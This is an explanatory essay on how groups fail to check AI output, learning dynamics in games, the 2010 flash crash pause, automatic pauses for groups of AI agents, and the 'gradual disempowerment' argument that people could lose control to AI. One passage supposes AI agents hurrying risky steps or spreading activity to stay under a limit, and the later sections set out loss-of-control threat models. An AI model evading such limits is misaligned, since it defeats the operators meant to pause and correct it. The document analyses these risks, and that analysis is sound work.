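| Companies | Chance that a given one checks | Average number that check | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |

As the number of companies grows, the chance that nobody checks an update approaches 10%, even though an average of 2.3 companies do the same work. Each company's expected gain is v − c, or nine hours, the same as if it checked every update itself. With a rota, ten companies would each spend an average of six minutes per update, and every update would be checked.

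A better tool does not necessarily reduce undetected errors. If errors become five times rarer, a check is worth only two hours, and the chance that none of ten companies checks rises from 7.7% to 46%. The share of updates with an undetected error then rises slightly, from 0.77% to 0.93%. In a very large group, that share stays at 1% however much the tool improves, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worth an hour. After that, nobody checks, and further improvements reduce the share of updates with undetected errors.

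Real users don't calculate these odds, but research suggests they behave in a similar way. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes more effort, and that explanations can increase their reliance whether or not the AI is right. In one of the studies it reviews, 22 professional analysts first checked what the AI had done, and didn't ask whether the results made sense unless something looked wrong. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), participants in programming contests described having little time, and checking seemed to be among the steps they were most likely to cut. They could not reliably judge the output in fields they did not fully understand.

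An employer can pay workers to check the work they delegate. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a reward that rises with the amount of checking leads more workers to check and fewer to let quality fall. The effect varies with the workers' abilities, and the employer has to be able to see the checking. This is harder for companies that share a tool but have no common employer to schedule the checking or pay for it.

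### How a population stops checking

In the volunteer's dilemma, a company will check if it expects nobody else to. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a worse case, in which each user does better by not checking, whatever the others do.

Hila distinguishes five strategies for using AI. In *reflective augmentation*, users treat the output as a prompt for their own reasoning and accept only conclusions they can reconstruct. In *collaborative synthesis*, they develop the work with the AI over several rounds. In *supervisory verification*, they audit the output before using it, and in *selective offloading*, they check it only when the stakes are high. In *instrumental delegation*, they accept the output unless an error is obvious.

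Users change strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. These influences can reinforce one another. Users who trust fluent output check less, notice fewer errors and so trust it more. Hila expects users who care most about quantity to settle on delegation, and those who care about understanding or reliability to settle on some form of selective checking.

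The choice between responsible use and delegation is then a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T > R > P > S. A user gets T by delegating while others check, R if everyone checks, P if everyone delegates, and S by checking alone. Checking benefits the group by producing reliable work that others can build on, but each user's contribution to that benefit is tiny.

To explain how delegation becomes hard to reverse, Hila adapts an equation that the economist Brian Arthur used for competing technologies. The value of delegating when n people do so is

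U(n) = P(n)/C + rn.

Here P(n) is the quality of the work and C is the effort it takes. The term rn is the advantage of working the same way as others, such as keeping up with their pace. Beyond some level of adoption, quality falls as n rises, because errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them.

Hila gives no numbers, but an example shows when this produces *lock-in*, a state that no user can profitably leave on their own. Suppose 100 people each do a job that, with checking, takes an hour and has a quality of 1. Delegating the job takes 0.4 hours and gives a quality of 0.9 − 0.006n. Each person also gains r = 0.01 for every person who works the same way, including themselves.

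| | Value to that person |
|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 2.00 |
| One person delegates, 99 check | 2.25 |
| Everyone delegates | 1.75 |
| One person checks, 99 delegate | 1.01 |

This fits Hila's prisoner's dilemma. Without the advantage of matching others, about 17 people would still check, because delegating is no longer worthwhile once 83 people delegate. When r is 0.01, nobody checks.

If delegating took 0.5 hours instead, the same equation would produce a stag hunt, in which everyone might check or everyone might delegate. Once 26 people delegated, the rest would gain by following them. A temporary rule could return the population to checking, and people would keep checking after the rule ended, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would go back to delegating. Hila calls lock-in a prisoner's dilemma, but the equation can produce either game.

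Hila expects delegation to spread most easily when people copy what they see others produce without discussing how they produced it. To prevent lock-in, people could discuss acceptable use and hold one another to what they agree, which is easier in small groups. Organisations could also require users to disclose how they used AI and where their information came from, and audit the results. A minority who value checking for its own sake could keep a population from delegating completely. Lock-in may end by itself if undetected errors become so common that nobody can tell good work from bad.

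This model is conceptual and includes no simulation or data to show how close any real population is to lock-in. Who benefits from a check determines whether this model or the volunteer's dilemma fits better. A company that finds a fault in a shared tool can warn every other user, so one volunteer is enough. An analyst who checks a report protects mainly the people who rely on that report, and thousands of other reports remain unchecked.

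### What a regulator has to know

Sensing is useful only to someone who knows how to respond. Ashby, whose table of letters illustrated requisite variety, later set out with the engineer Roger Conant to prove that anyone who controls a system well must have a model of it (Conant and Ashby, 1970, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*).

Their proof concerns a system that produces events with fixed frequencies and a regulator that responds to each event. The event and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulators are those whose outcomes vary least, as measured by *entropy*, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by shifting towards one of the responses, so it is not among the best. The best regulators'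 responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and a regulator can use just one of those responses every time without changing its outcomes. The simplest of the best regulators thus follows a rule that assigns one response to each event, such as "Y after 1, X after 2, Z after 3" in Ashby's table.

Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model of the system, because the regulator's actions mirror the system's events. Their *good regulator theorem* proves less than its title suggests. It covers only the simplest of the best regulators, as they acknowledge. It also measures success by how consistent the results are, whether or not they are good, so a delivery company that lost every parcel would score perfectly. A table of responses is also a model only in a weak sense, since it need not predict anything.

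*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader version that covers any agent that keeps itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which the agent updates consistently as it senses more. But the beliefs may be trivial, as they are for the regulator in Ashby's table when its opponent always picks row 2. An agent needs a detailed model when it has to respond differently to different events.

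The original theorem also assumes that the frequencies of events stay constant or change slowly. Twenty years of storm records fit this assumption well, but a delivery company's rivals and drivers may change their behaviour in response to its plans.

### When people adapt to the forecast

A car designed to yield whenever a collision is possible looks like the safest choice if other drivers are a fixed source of uncertainty. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, modelled what happens when drivers learn that the car always yields. These are a driver's payoffs in one of their simulated settings:

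| | Car is cautious | Car is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver is cautious** | 65.5 | 17.9 |
| **Driver is aggressive** | 96.8 | −69.2 |

Drivers do better by being aggressive against a car that always yields, and over time they all become aggressive. The risk per encounter rises from 0.078%, when both sides are cautious, to 0.109%. A designer who had measured drivers' behaviour before introducing the car would have underestimated the danger.

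With these payoffs, drivers would prefer caution if the car yielded in slightly less than 74% of encounters, and the risk would then be about 0.086%. Few regulators would want to approve a car designed to be aggressive a quarter of the time. The cautious car is also not always a mistake, because in two of the four types of encounter that Zhang and colleagues studied, one cautious and one aggressive vehicle were safer together than two cautious ones. On a road with falling rocks, for example, the mixed pair was safer because it took less time to settle who should go first.

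The designer has an advantage in this model because the drivers do not try to predict the designer. When both sides predict each other, acting on a correct forecast can make it wrong. A goalkeeper who notices that a striker usually shoots left will dive left, and a striker who notices this will shoot right. Foster and Young prove in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games where players are uncertain about one another's payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. More data would not solve the problem, because each player's attempt to use the data changes what the other does.

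### Learning in circles

If players cannot reliably predict each other, they may still learn by trial and error, and an outside observer might hope to predict where that learning leads. *Replicator dynamics* is a standard model of it. Players use a move more often if it has done better than their average, and less often if it has done worse. For the first of two players,

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff),

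where xᵢ is how often the player uses move i, and both payoffs depend on the other player's current habits. The equation comes from biology, where x is the share of a population with some trait, but it also describes a limiting case of reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, as *Coupled Replicator Equations* shows.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the second player chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Against that mix, paper earns 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so the first player plays more paper. Scissors then becomes profitable for the second player, and as the second player uses it more, rock becomes profitable for the first. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, but players who start with a different mix and adjust in this way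 circle around the equilibrium without getting closer.

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) made one change, letting ties favour one player at the other's expense. In their example, two broadcasters choose a programme for the same hour. Viewers prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport, a cycle like the one that divided the three directors. If both broadcasters show the same type of programme, the one that makes better programmes wins more viewers.

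With this change, some starting points still led to regular motion, but others led to *chaos*, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. When a tie was worth 0.25 to one player and −0.25 to the other, three of the five starting points the researchers report in detail were chaotic. When the values were 0.5 and −0.5, four were. At one of these points, small differences grew at a rate of 0.049 per unit of time, so an error in measuring the players' habits would double every 14 units. Measuring those habits ten times as precisely would extend a forecast by only about 47 units. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody could tell in advance which type a given starting point would produce.

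Sato and colleagues argue that chaos need not mean the players are learning badly. If one player's habits changed in a regular way, the other could work out the pattern and exploit it. When neither player can find a pattern, looking for one doesn't help them do better.

People can also fall into cycles. In experiments reported in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, groups playing a many-player version of rock-paper-scissors settled into a steady, profitable cycle. The payoffs help determine whether play settles down. According to *Incentive and stability in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), if a loss is worth 0 and a tie is worth 1, replicator dynamics converges to the equilibrium when a win is worth more than 2, circles it when a win is worth exactly 2, and moves away from it when a win is worth less. Whoever sets the payoffs may therefore be able to make such a system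 settle down.

### No rule that always finds the equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that a better learning rule cannot solve the problem if it belongs to the very broad class of *uncoupled* rules. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most realistic learning is uncoupled, since people can often see what others do but not how much they gain from it.

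One example has three players, who could be food vans A, B and C choosing between the north and south ends of a park. A wants to be at the other end from B, B from C, and C from A. They cannot all succeed because there are only two ends, and the only equilibrium is for each van to choose an end at random, with equal probability.

Suppose an uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in this game and in every game with slightly different payoffs. In equilibrium, C must have no reason to prefer either end, so A's odds depend on C's payoffs. If C's payoffs changed slightly, A might have to go north 51% of the time, while B and C still went north 50% of the time. The rule would then have to keep A at 51% when the others are at 50%. Since A does not know C's payoffs, its rule must also keep it there in the original game, where 51% is a small deviation from equilibrium. The same argument applies to B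 and C, so none of the vans corrects its own small deviations. The equilibrium can be stable only if the three vans' rates of self-correction add up to a negative number, but all three are zero, so some small disturbance must grow.

The argument covers rules that adjust smoothly and without chance from the current state of play, but it leaves open whether players who knew everyone's payoffs could do better. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found that this knowledge is not always enough. They studied a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a continuous loop of equilibria, and proved that under any continuous rule without chance or memory, play from some starting points does not converge to these equilibria. For some games, such rules cannot even reliably reach an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than 0.09, on a scale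 from 0 to 1, by changing strategy.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that the main result is limited because its game depends on numerical coincidences that almost no games have, and its proof uses a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, one rule that works is to pick an equilibrium and have every player move straight towards it. But players would first have to compute the equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for games in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always works has a similar problem, and have proved this for two families of rules.

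These theorems show that no rule is guaranteed to work in every game, but many rules may still work in most games that matter. Some learning rules do converge in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in certain games where players' interests largely coincide. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that if players sometimes experiment at random and remember the last two rounds, an uncoupled rule can lead them to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if one exists.

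Results for larger games are mixed. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions, in which players gradually shift towards actions that have given them high payoffs. The range of conditions under which the players settle on a single outcome shrinks to nothing as their number grows. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) reports more encouraging results for games with many players but few actions each. If such a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, simple adaptive play usually finds it, because players can nearly always reach it through a series of individual improvements. Drivers choosing between two roads are closer to this case than traders choosing among thousands of strategies are.

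Forgetful players are easier to predict, partly because they pay less attention to what works. Sanders and colleagues simulated games with three players and 20 actions. In separate runs, play settled down quickly when players discounted the past by 10% a round, cycled at 3.8% and was chaotic at 3.7%. At 1%, the probability of choosing an action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰ over time. Learning speed also affects stability. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, a population that settles down when its members learn slowly can become unstable or chaotic when they learn faster.

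### What stays predictable

Chaotic play can still have predictable average payoffs. In the game that Sato and colleagues studied, every path gives each player the same average payoff as the equilibrium, although payoffs vary more from one round to the next. A broadcaster that can survive a few bad weeks may therefore not care which path play follows.

Observers can also settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator chooses a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. In the earlier game of chicken, a traffic light that let each driver dare half the time while telling the other to swerve would give both an average of 3 and prevent every crash. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules do lead to correlated equilibria. The players need no mediator, because their shared history of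 play can coordinate them.

This answers the claim that learning players are unpredictable, but the prediction may be vague. The two drivers who must meet at a depot have many correlated equilibria: both always go north, both always go south, or any mixture of these two outcomes. A manager who knows only that the drivers will reach one of these equilibria does not know which depot to staff.

Milionis and colleagues note that guarantees about averages can hold while day-to-day play cycles, moves away from the equilibrium or becomes chaotic. An insurer with enough reserves can tolerate this, but a power grid operator cannot, because supply has to match demand at every moment and a morning surplus does not make up for an evening blackout. A controller in the operator's position doesn't need to predict the whole path if it can detect trouble and interrupt it in time.

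### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-known example of such an interruption is from the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then largely recovered. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published their final findings on 30 September. The CFTC lists them on its page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

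The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to protect its investments against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, absorbed the sales for nine minutes, then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves for another minute and a half.

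A simple calculation shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times in the next minute, counting the original sale. If other trading contributes a volume F each minute, then

next minute's volume = F + 0.09 × m × this minute's volume.

If m is 1, volume settles at about 1.1F. If m is 10, it settles at 10F, and the program sells nine times as much as when m is 1. If m is above 11.1, volume and sales grow every minute, just as the prices of the fly book grew because the product of the two sellers' multipliers was more than 1. The programmer could not have found this limit by studying the selling program alone, because m depends on how other traders respond.

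Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. According to a passage of the report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), investors selling for reasons other than rapid trading sold over 80,000 contracts net in that time, while comparable buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers showed more interest, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

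During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute them (IFM, 2011). The safeguard is meant to stop a chain reaction in which falling prices trigger automatic sell orders that push prices down further. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and has an interest in its safeguards looking good, says the pause let traders supply the missing buy orders. Slides that the SEC (2010) presented in May also date the rebound from the pause, which gives CME Group's account some support. However, one event cannot show how much further prices would have fallen without the pause.

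After the pause, the program that had started the trouble went on selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange only had to interrupt the loop long enough for buyers to arrive, which it could do without finding out who was responsible or predicting what each trader would do.

But the exchange could pause trading only in its own market. Around 2:45 a second shortage of buyers developed in individual shares, some of which traded at absurd prices before the market recovered. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if prices were falling because of major news. In that case, traders would still have a reason to sell when the pause ended.

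### A pause for groups of AI agents

The faster the players respond to one another, the sooner someone must intervene. The sellers of the fly book changed their prices once a day. At that rate, the price could rise about fivefold between weekly checks and about 1,250-fold between monthly ones. If their software had updated once a second, the price would have gone from $135 to $23 million in under a minute. A human reviewer would probably not catch that, so a pause has to be automatic to give people time to think.

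The safeguard of 2010 had advantages that safeguards for groups of AI agents may lack. Every E-Mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop them all. Agents that run on one company's computers can have a similar central point, but agents from different companies may meet by email, on websites or in shared software, and nobody can pause all of these at once. The exchange could also detect trouble from prices and orders. An operator of AI agents could watch for sudden increases in messages, spending or requests for access, but these signals would be less reliable for detecting a slow decline in the quality of the agents' work than for detecting runaway messaging.

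Stopping must also be safe. Investors lose little if they cannot trade for five seconds, but a car cannot simply stop on a motorway, and agents that balance a power grid have to keep it running. These systems need a simple fallback, such as returning to fixed settings or handing over to an operator who is ready to take control. Someone must also use the pause well. In 2010, buyers entered the market during the pause. A pause for AI agents might only delay the trouble if nobody checks what they were doing and they resume with the same instructions.

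Finally, players may plan around a pause. A trader who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell first, which could bring on the stop sooner. An AI agent with a deadline might hurry to finish a risky step before a limit takes effect, or spread out its activity to stay below the limit. The designer of such a safeguard would have to test it with agents that know about it, because testing it with unaware agents cannot show whether they would try to get around it.

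Researchers have begun to describe where such feedback could arise. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* (January 2026) reported on a graphical language developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany. Designers can use it to draw how agents, people and their surroundings influence one another, and look for dangerous loops before they build a system. In one of the researchers' scenarios, agents manage electricity for households, groups of households and whole countries, and ordinary responses to prices and messages affect the stability of the grid. In another, agents assess people for welfare services, and their judgements build up into lasting scores that affect who gets help. Other patterns the researchers identify include agents that learn from one another's output until its quality declines. Because these are scenarios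 rather than measurements, they show what designers should look for but not how often it happens.

The attack on Hugging Face is firmer evidence that agents can reinforce one another's behaviour in practice, and it shows how hard they are to pause. A safeguard could have worked at a central point such as their message board, but OpenAI did not know the board would exist, so it could not have placed a limit on it in advance. It could instead have limited the network connections that the agents needed to reach any board.

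## The argument that people could lose control without anyone taking it

An exchange can pause trading because it can see prices crash and has the power to stop them. A slower loss of control might give people no clear moment to act, and might take away their power to act as it went on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could permanently end human influence over economies, states and cultures even if no AI system ever seizes power. Their argument can be set out as five premises:

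1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI can replace the work and make the consent less necessary.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people.
4. No single firm, state or person can halt the process.
5. As AI takes over their roles, people lose the means to correct the process.

If all five hold, people will eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even though everyone only followed ordinary incentives. Kulveit and colleagues think this could even lead to extinction, because keeping humanity alive takes a large share of the world's resources.

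### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible but more important influence because institutions need them. A delivery company listens to its drivers partly because it cannot deliver anything without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms mostly need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the damage these ideologies could do before dying out.

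The best evidence for the first premise comes from *rentier states*, which get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments depend less on the public and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The pattern has exceptions. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, though it was already one before. Rich countries also support many pensioners who will never work again, though pensioners have votes and working relatives. These cases show that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but not how long they would last if hardly anyone's work were needed.

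The fifth premise explains why ordinary checks and balances might fail. If AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI profits to support everyone. Citizens would still have an income, but they would depend on the state they once funded, so they would have less leverage if it stopped serving them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising against limits on it.

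### Earlier versions

Kulveit and colleagues credit several predecessors. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure. The closest forerunner is Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), which describes a disaster caused by many interacting companies and AI systems rather than one dominant machine. Critch's main idea was the *robust agent-agnostic process*, which leads to the same result whichever actors carry out the steps. If one delivery company refuses to automate, another takes its customers and the process continues, as in the fourth premise.

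Critch and Stuart Russell returned to the story in 2023, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. In it, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those respond faster too. Eventually they form a closed "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers, and so has no commercial reason to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to states and culture, and add that each can weaken the others.

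### Why firms would automate more than they want to

A firm's laid-off workers are also customers, mostly of other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) use this fact to test whether firms that foresee the damage from mass layoffs would lay off fewer workers.

In the model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to give to AI. Suppose a task costs 100 in wages or 30 with AI, so automating it saves 70. The displaced worker makes up 30% of the lost wage through a new job or other support, and so has 70 less to spend. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, so the firms' combined sales fall by 35. The firm that automates keeps the whole saving of 70, but because the firms share sales equally, it loses only 35/N in sales. With ten firms, that is 3.50, and its rivals together lose the other 31.50.

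Each further task is harder to automate. Suppose that introducing AI into the next task costs 100α, where α is the share of tasks already automated. A firm stops when

100α = 70 − 35/N.

If the firms chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss of 35 and stop at 35%. The proportions for wages and spending come from the paper's illustration, but the scale of the integration cost is an assumption made here to give concrete percentages.

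| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Rise in profit per task | Workers' income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | 6.1 | 24.5% |
| Two | 52.5% | 4.6 | 36.8% |
| Ten | 66.5% | 1.2 | 46.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

With very many firms, each ignores almost all the demand it destroys, and they automate at twice the rate that would be best for them jointly. In this example, the extra automation cancels the firms' entire gain. Averaged over all tasks, each firm saves 49 in wages but spends 24.5 on integration and loses 24.5 in sales. Workers lose almost half their income, and the owners are no better off.

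Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so better forecasts would not help. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would hold, which is right if firms choose only once. If they chose every year and could rehire, cooperation could last among any number of firms if the discount factor were at least 1/2, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In practice, though, layoffs are hard to reverse, and cheating is harder to trace among many firms.

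So the model supports the third premise, but it measures excess automation by lost profit rather than lost human influence. Even cooperating firms replace 35% of the work. If integration became much easier, so that the cost in the example fell from 100α to 35α or less, cooperating firms would automate all the work, leaving no jobs, and none of that automation would be excess by the model's measure.

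In the basic model, wages and output are also fixed, and owners buy nothing from the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions and find that the excess persists. More productive AI increases it, because each firm expects to win customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all firms do the same. The model represents new kinds of work only as a fixed share of lost income that workers recover, and the excess would disappear if they recovered all of it. The model has no voters or lobbyists, and its owners make every decision themselves, so it cannot be used to test whether people would lose the means to change course.

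### If owners and voters keep their rights

People would still own companies and elect governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might not let them reverse the process, because rights can survive while less and less depends on them. Legislators might rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Owners who insisted on reviewing every decision would lose business to those who did not. Wealth does not guarantee that people keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

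But those entrepreneurs were people, as are the rulers of rentier states, so both examples show some people losing power to others. For everyone to lose it, the new owners and rulers must also be unable to direct their AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because AI will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. This is the least tested part of the argument. If it is wrong, the same pressures would leave a small group in control, which would be a different disaster.

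Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose people direct 95% of spending today and AI systems direct 5%, and that spending by people grows 3% a year while spending by AI systems grows 10%. After 50 years, people would spend more than four times as much as today, but their share would have fallen to 42%.

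Whether this reduces control depends on the goal. A household with enough money can buy coffee whatever anyone else spends, but it may have to outbid an AI company for land or electricity. If people are outbid often enough, they face *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more direct route to the same result, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford necessities.

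### Whether societies would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each development reinforces the danger, and none provokes a reaction strong enough to slow it. Jedlička attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts. Historians of technology have found that society also shapes technology. One of them, Alex Roland, says that an invention creates a possibility and people decide whether to pursue it.

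Resistance could also begin before AI can replace most people. Jedlička argues that people will act on what they expect AI to do, just as enough customers who believe a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money. A *social singularity* is an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome it, and they believe people can still intervene successfully. The disagreement is mostly about timing, as a simple equation shows. Let x be the share of human work that AI has replaced. Competition raises x at a constant rate p. People resist more as x rises because they have more reason to, but their means of resisting shrink with the work they still do. If resistance is proportional to both, then

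rate of change of x = p − r × x(1 − x),

where r is how strongly people react. Resistance peaks at r/4, when AI has replaced half the work. If p is larger than that, nothing stops the process. If r is 1 and p is 0.2, it stops at 28%, as Jedlička would expect. But if some shock carried x past 72%, people would have too little leverage left and the process would run to the end, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The numbers are invented, and real resistance may depend on much besides work. Still, the equation shows why it matters how early people react. In 2026 they were already calling for AI development to slow down, which supports Jedlička, but the labs had not agreed to a speed limit.

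Jedlička also objects that accounts of gradual loss of control do not specify the social mechanisms that would produce it. *The AI Layoff Trap* supplies an economic mechanism, and *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a political one, in which governments respond to visible crises and neglect slow dangers. Each crisis draws experts away from prevention, which makes human judgement seem slow and costly and encourages further delegation to AI. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people can contest decisions and funding follows impact. These dates depend on equations that Sahoo chose, in which recovery becomes infeasible below a threshold, and are not forecasts. The mechanism is specific enough to check, for example by counting how many staff a ministry moves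 from prevention to emergencies and how many return.

### Gradual or sudden

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, models a shock of the kind that could push an economy past the point where resistance is effective. The paper distinguishes an agent's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. Competence raises what each member of a firm produces, while coordination determines how large the firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits of dividing the work.

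In their worked example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, where y is its members' average coordination. Ordinary workers have a y of 0.75, so their firms work best with six members. At 0.9 the best size is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member.

Combining people with different skills makes them harder to replace at first than the second premise suggests. For example, six programmers who write badly produce 5.0 units each as a team. A team of three such programmers and three writers who program badly produces 13.8 units per person, although no one's skills have improved. A human team can therefore outperform AI that is more capable than the average person. AI displaces people gradually while it works inside mixed firms. Once AI agents coordinate well enough to form their own firms, those firms can outcompete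 human ones, and human employment can fall suddenly.

Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios rather than forecasts, and argue that current AI agents still coordinate poorly. If the model is roughly right, "gradual" disempowerment may include an abrupt stage, which may be hard to foresee from employment or pay figures. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

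### What the evidence of 2026 bears on

Some firms have already attributed large job cuts to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. An executive's explanation is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, since a company may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

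Studies of young workers, who might feel the effects first, have reached different conclusions. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes.

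These findings are relevant to the second premise. They are consistent with AI having begun to replace some junior work but not workers in general. They provide little evidence about competition, because a monopolist with the same technology would also hire fewer juniors, and no evidence about whether people could still reverse the change.

Expert opinion covers more of the argument, though less directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts judged how much harm 24 risks might cause over the next five years. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field.

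Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe AI, came joint first for severity, with an average of 3.49 out of 5 and a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. Concentration of power scored 3.47, with an 18% chance of catastrophe. The experts estimated that pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would lower those chances to 7% and 11% respectively. Neither multi-agent risks nor loss of human agency was among the five most severe risks, or among the five that the experts most often named as top concerns. The experts therefore seem more worried about some people taking control than about nobody having it.

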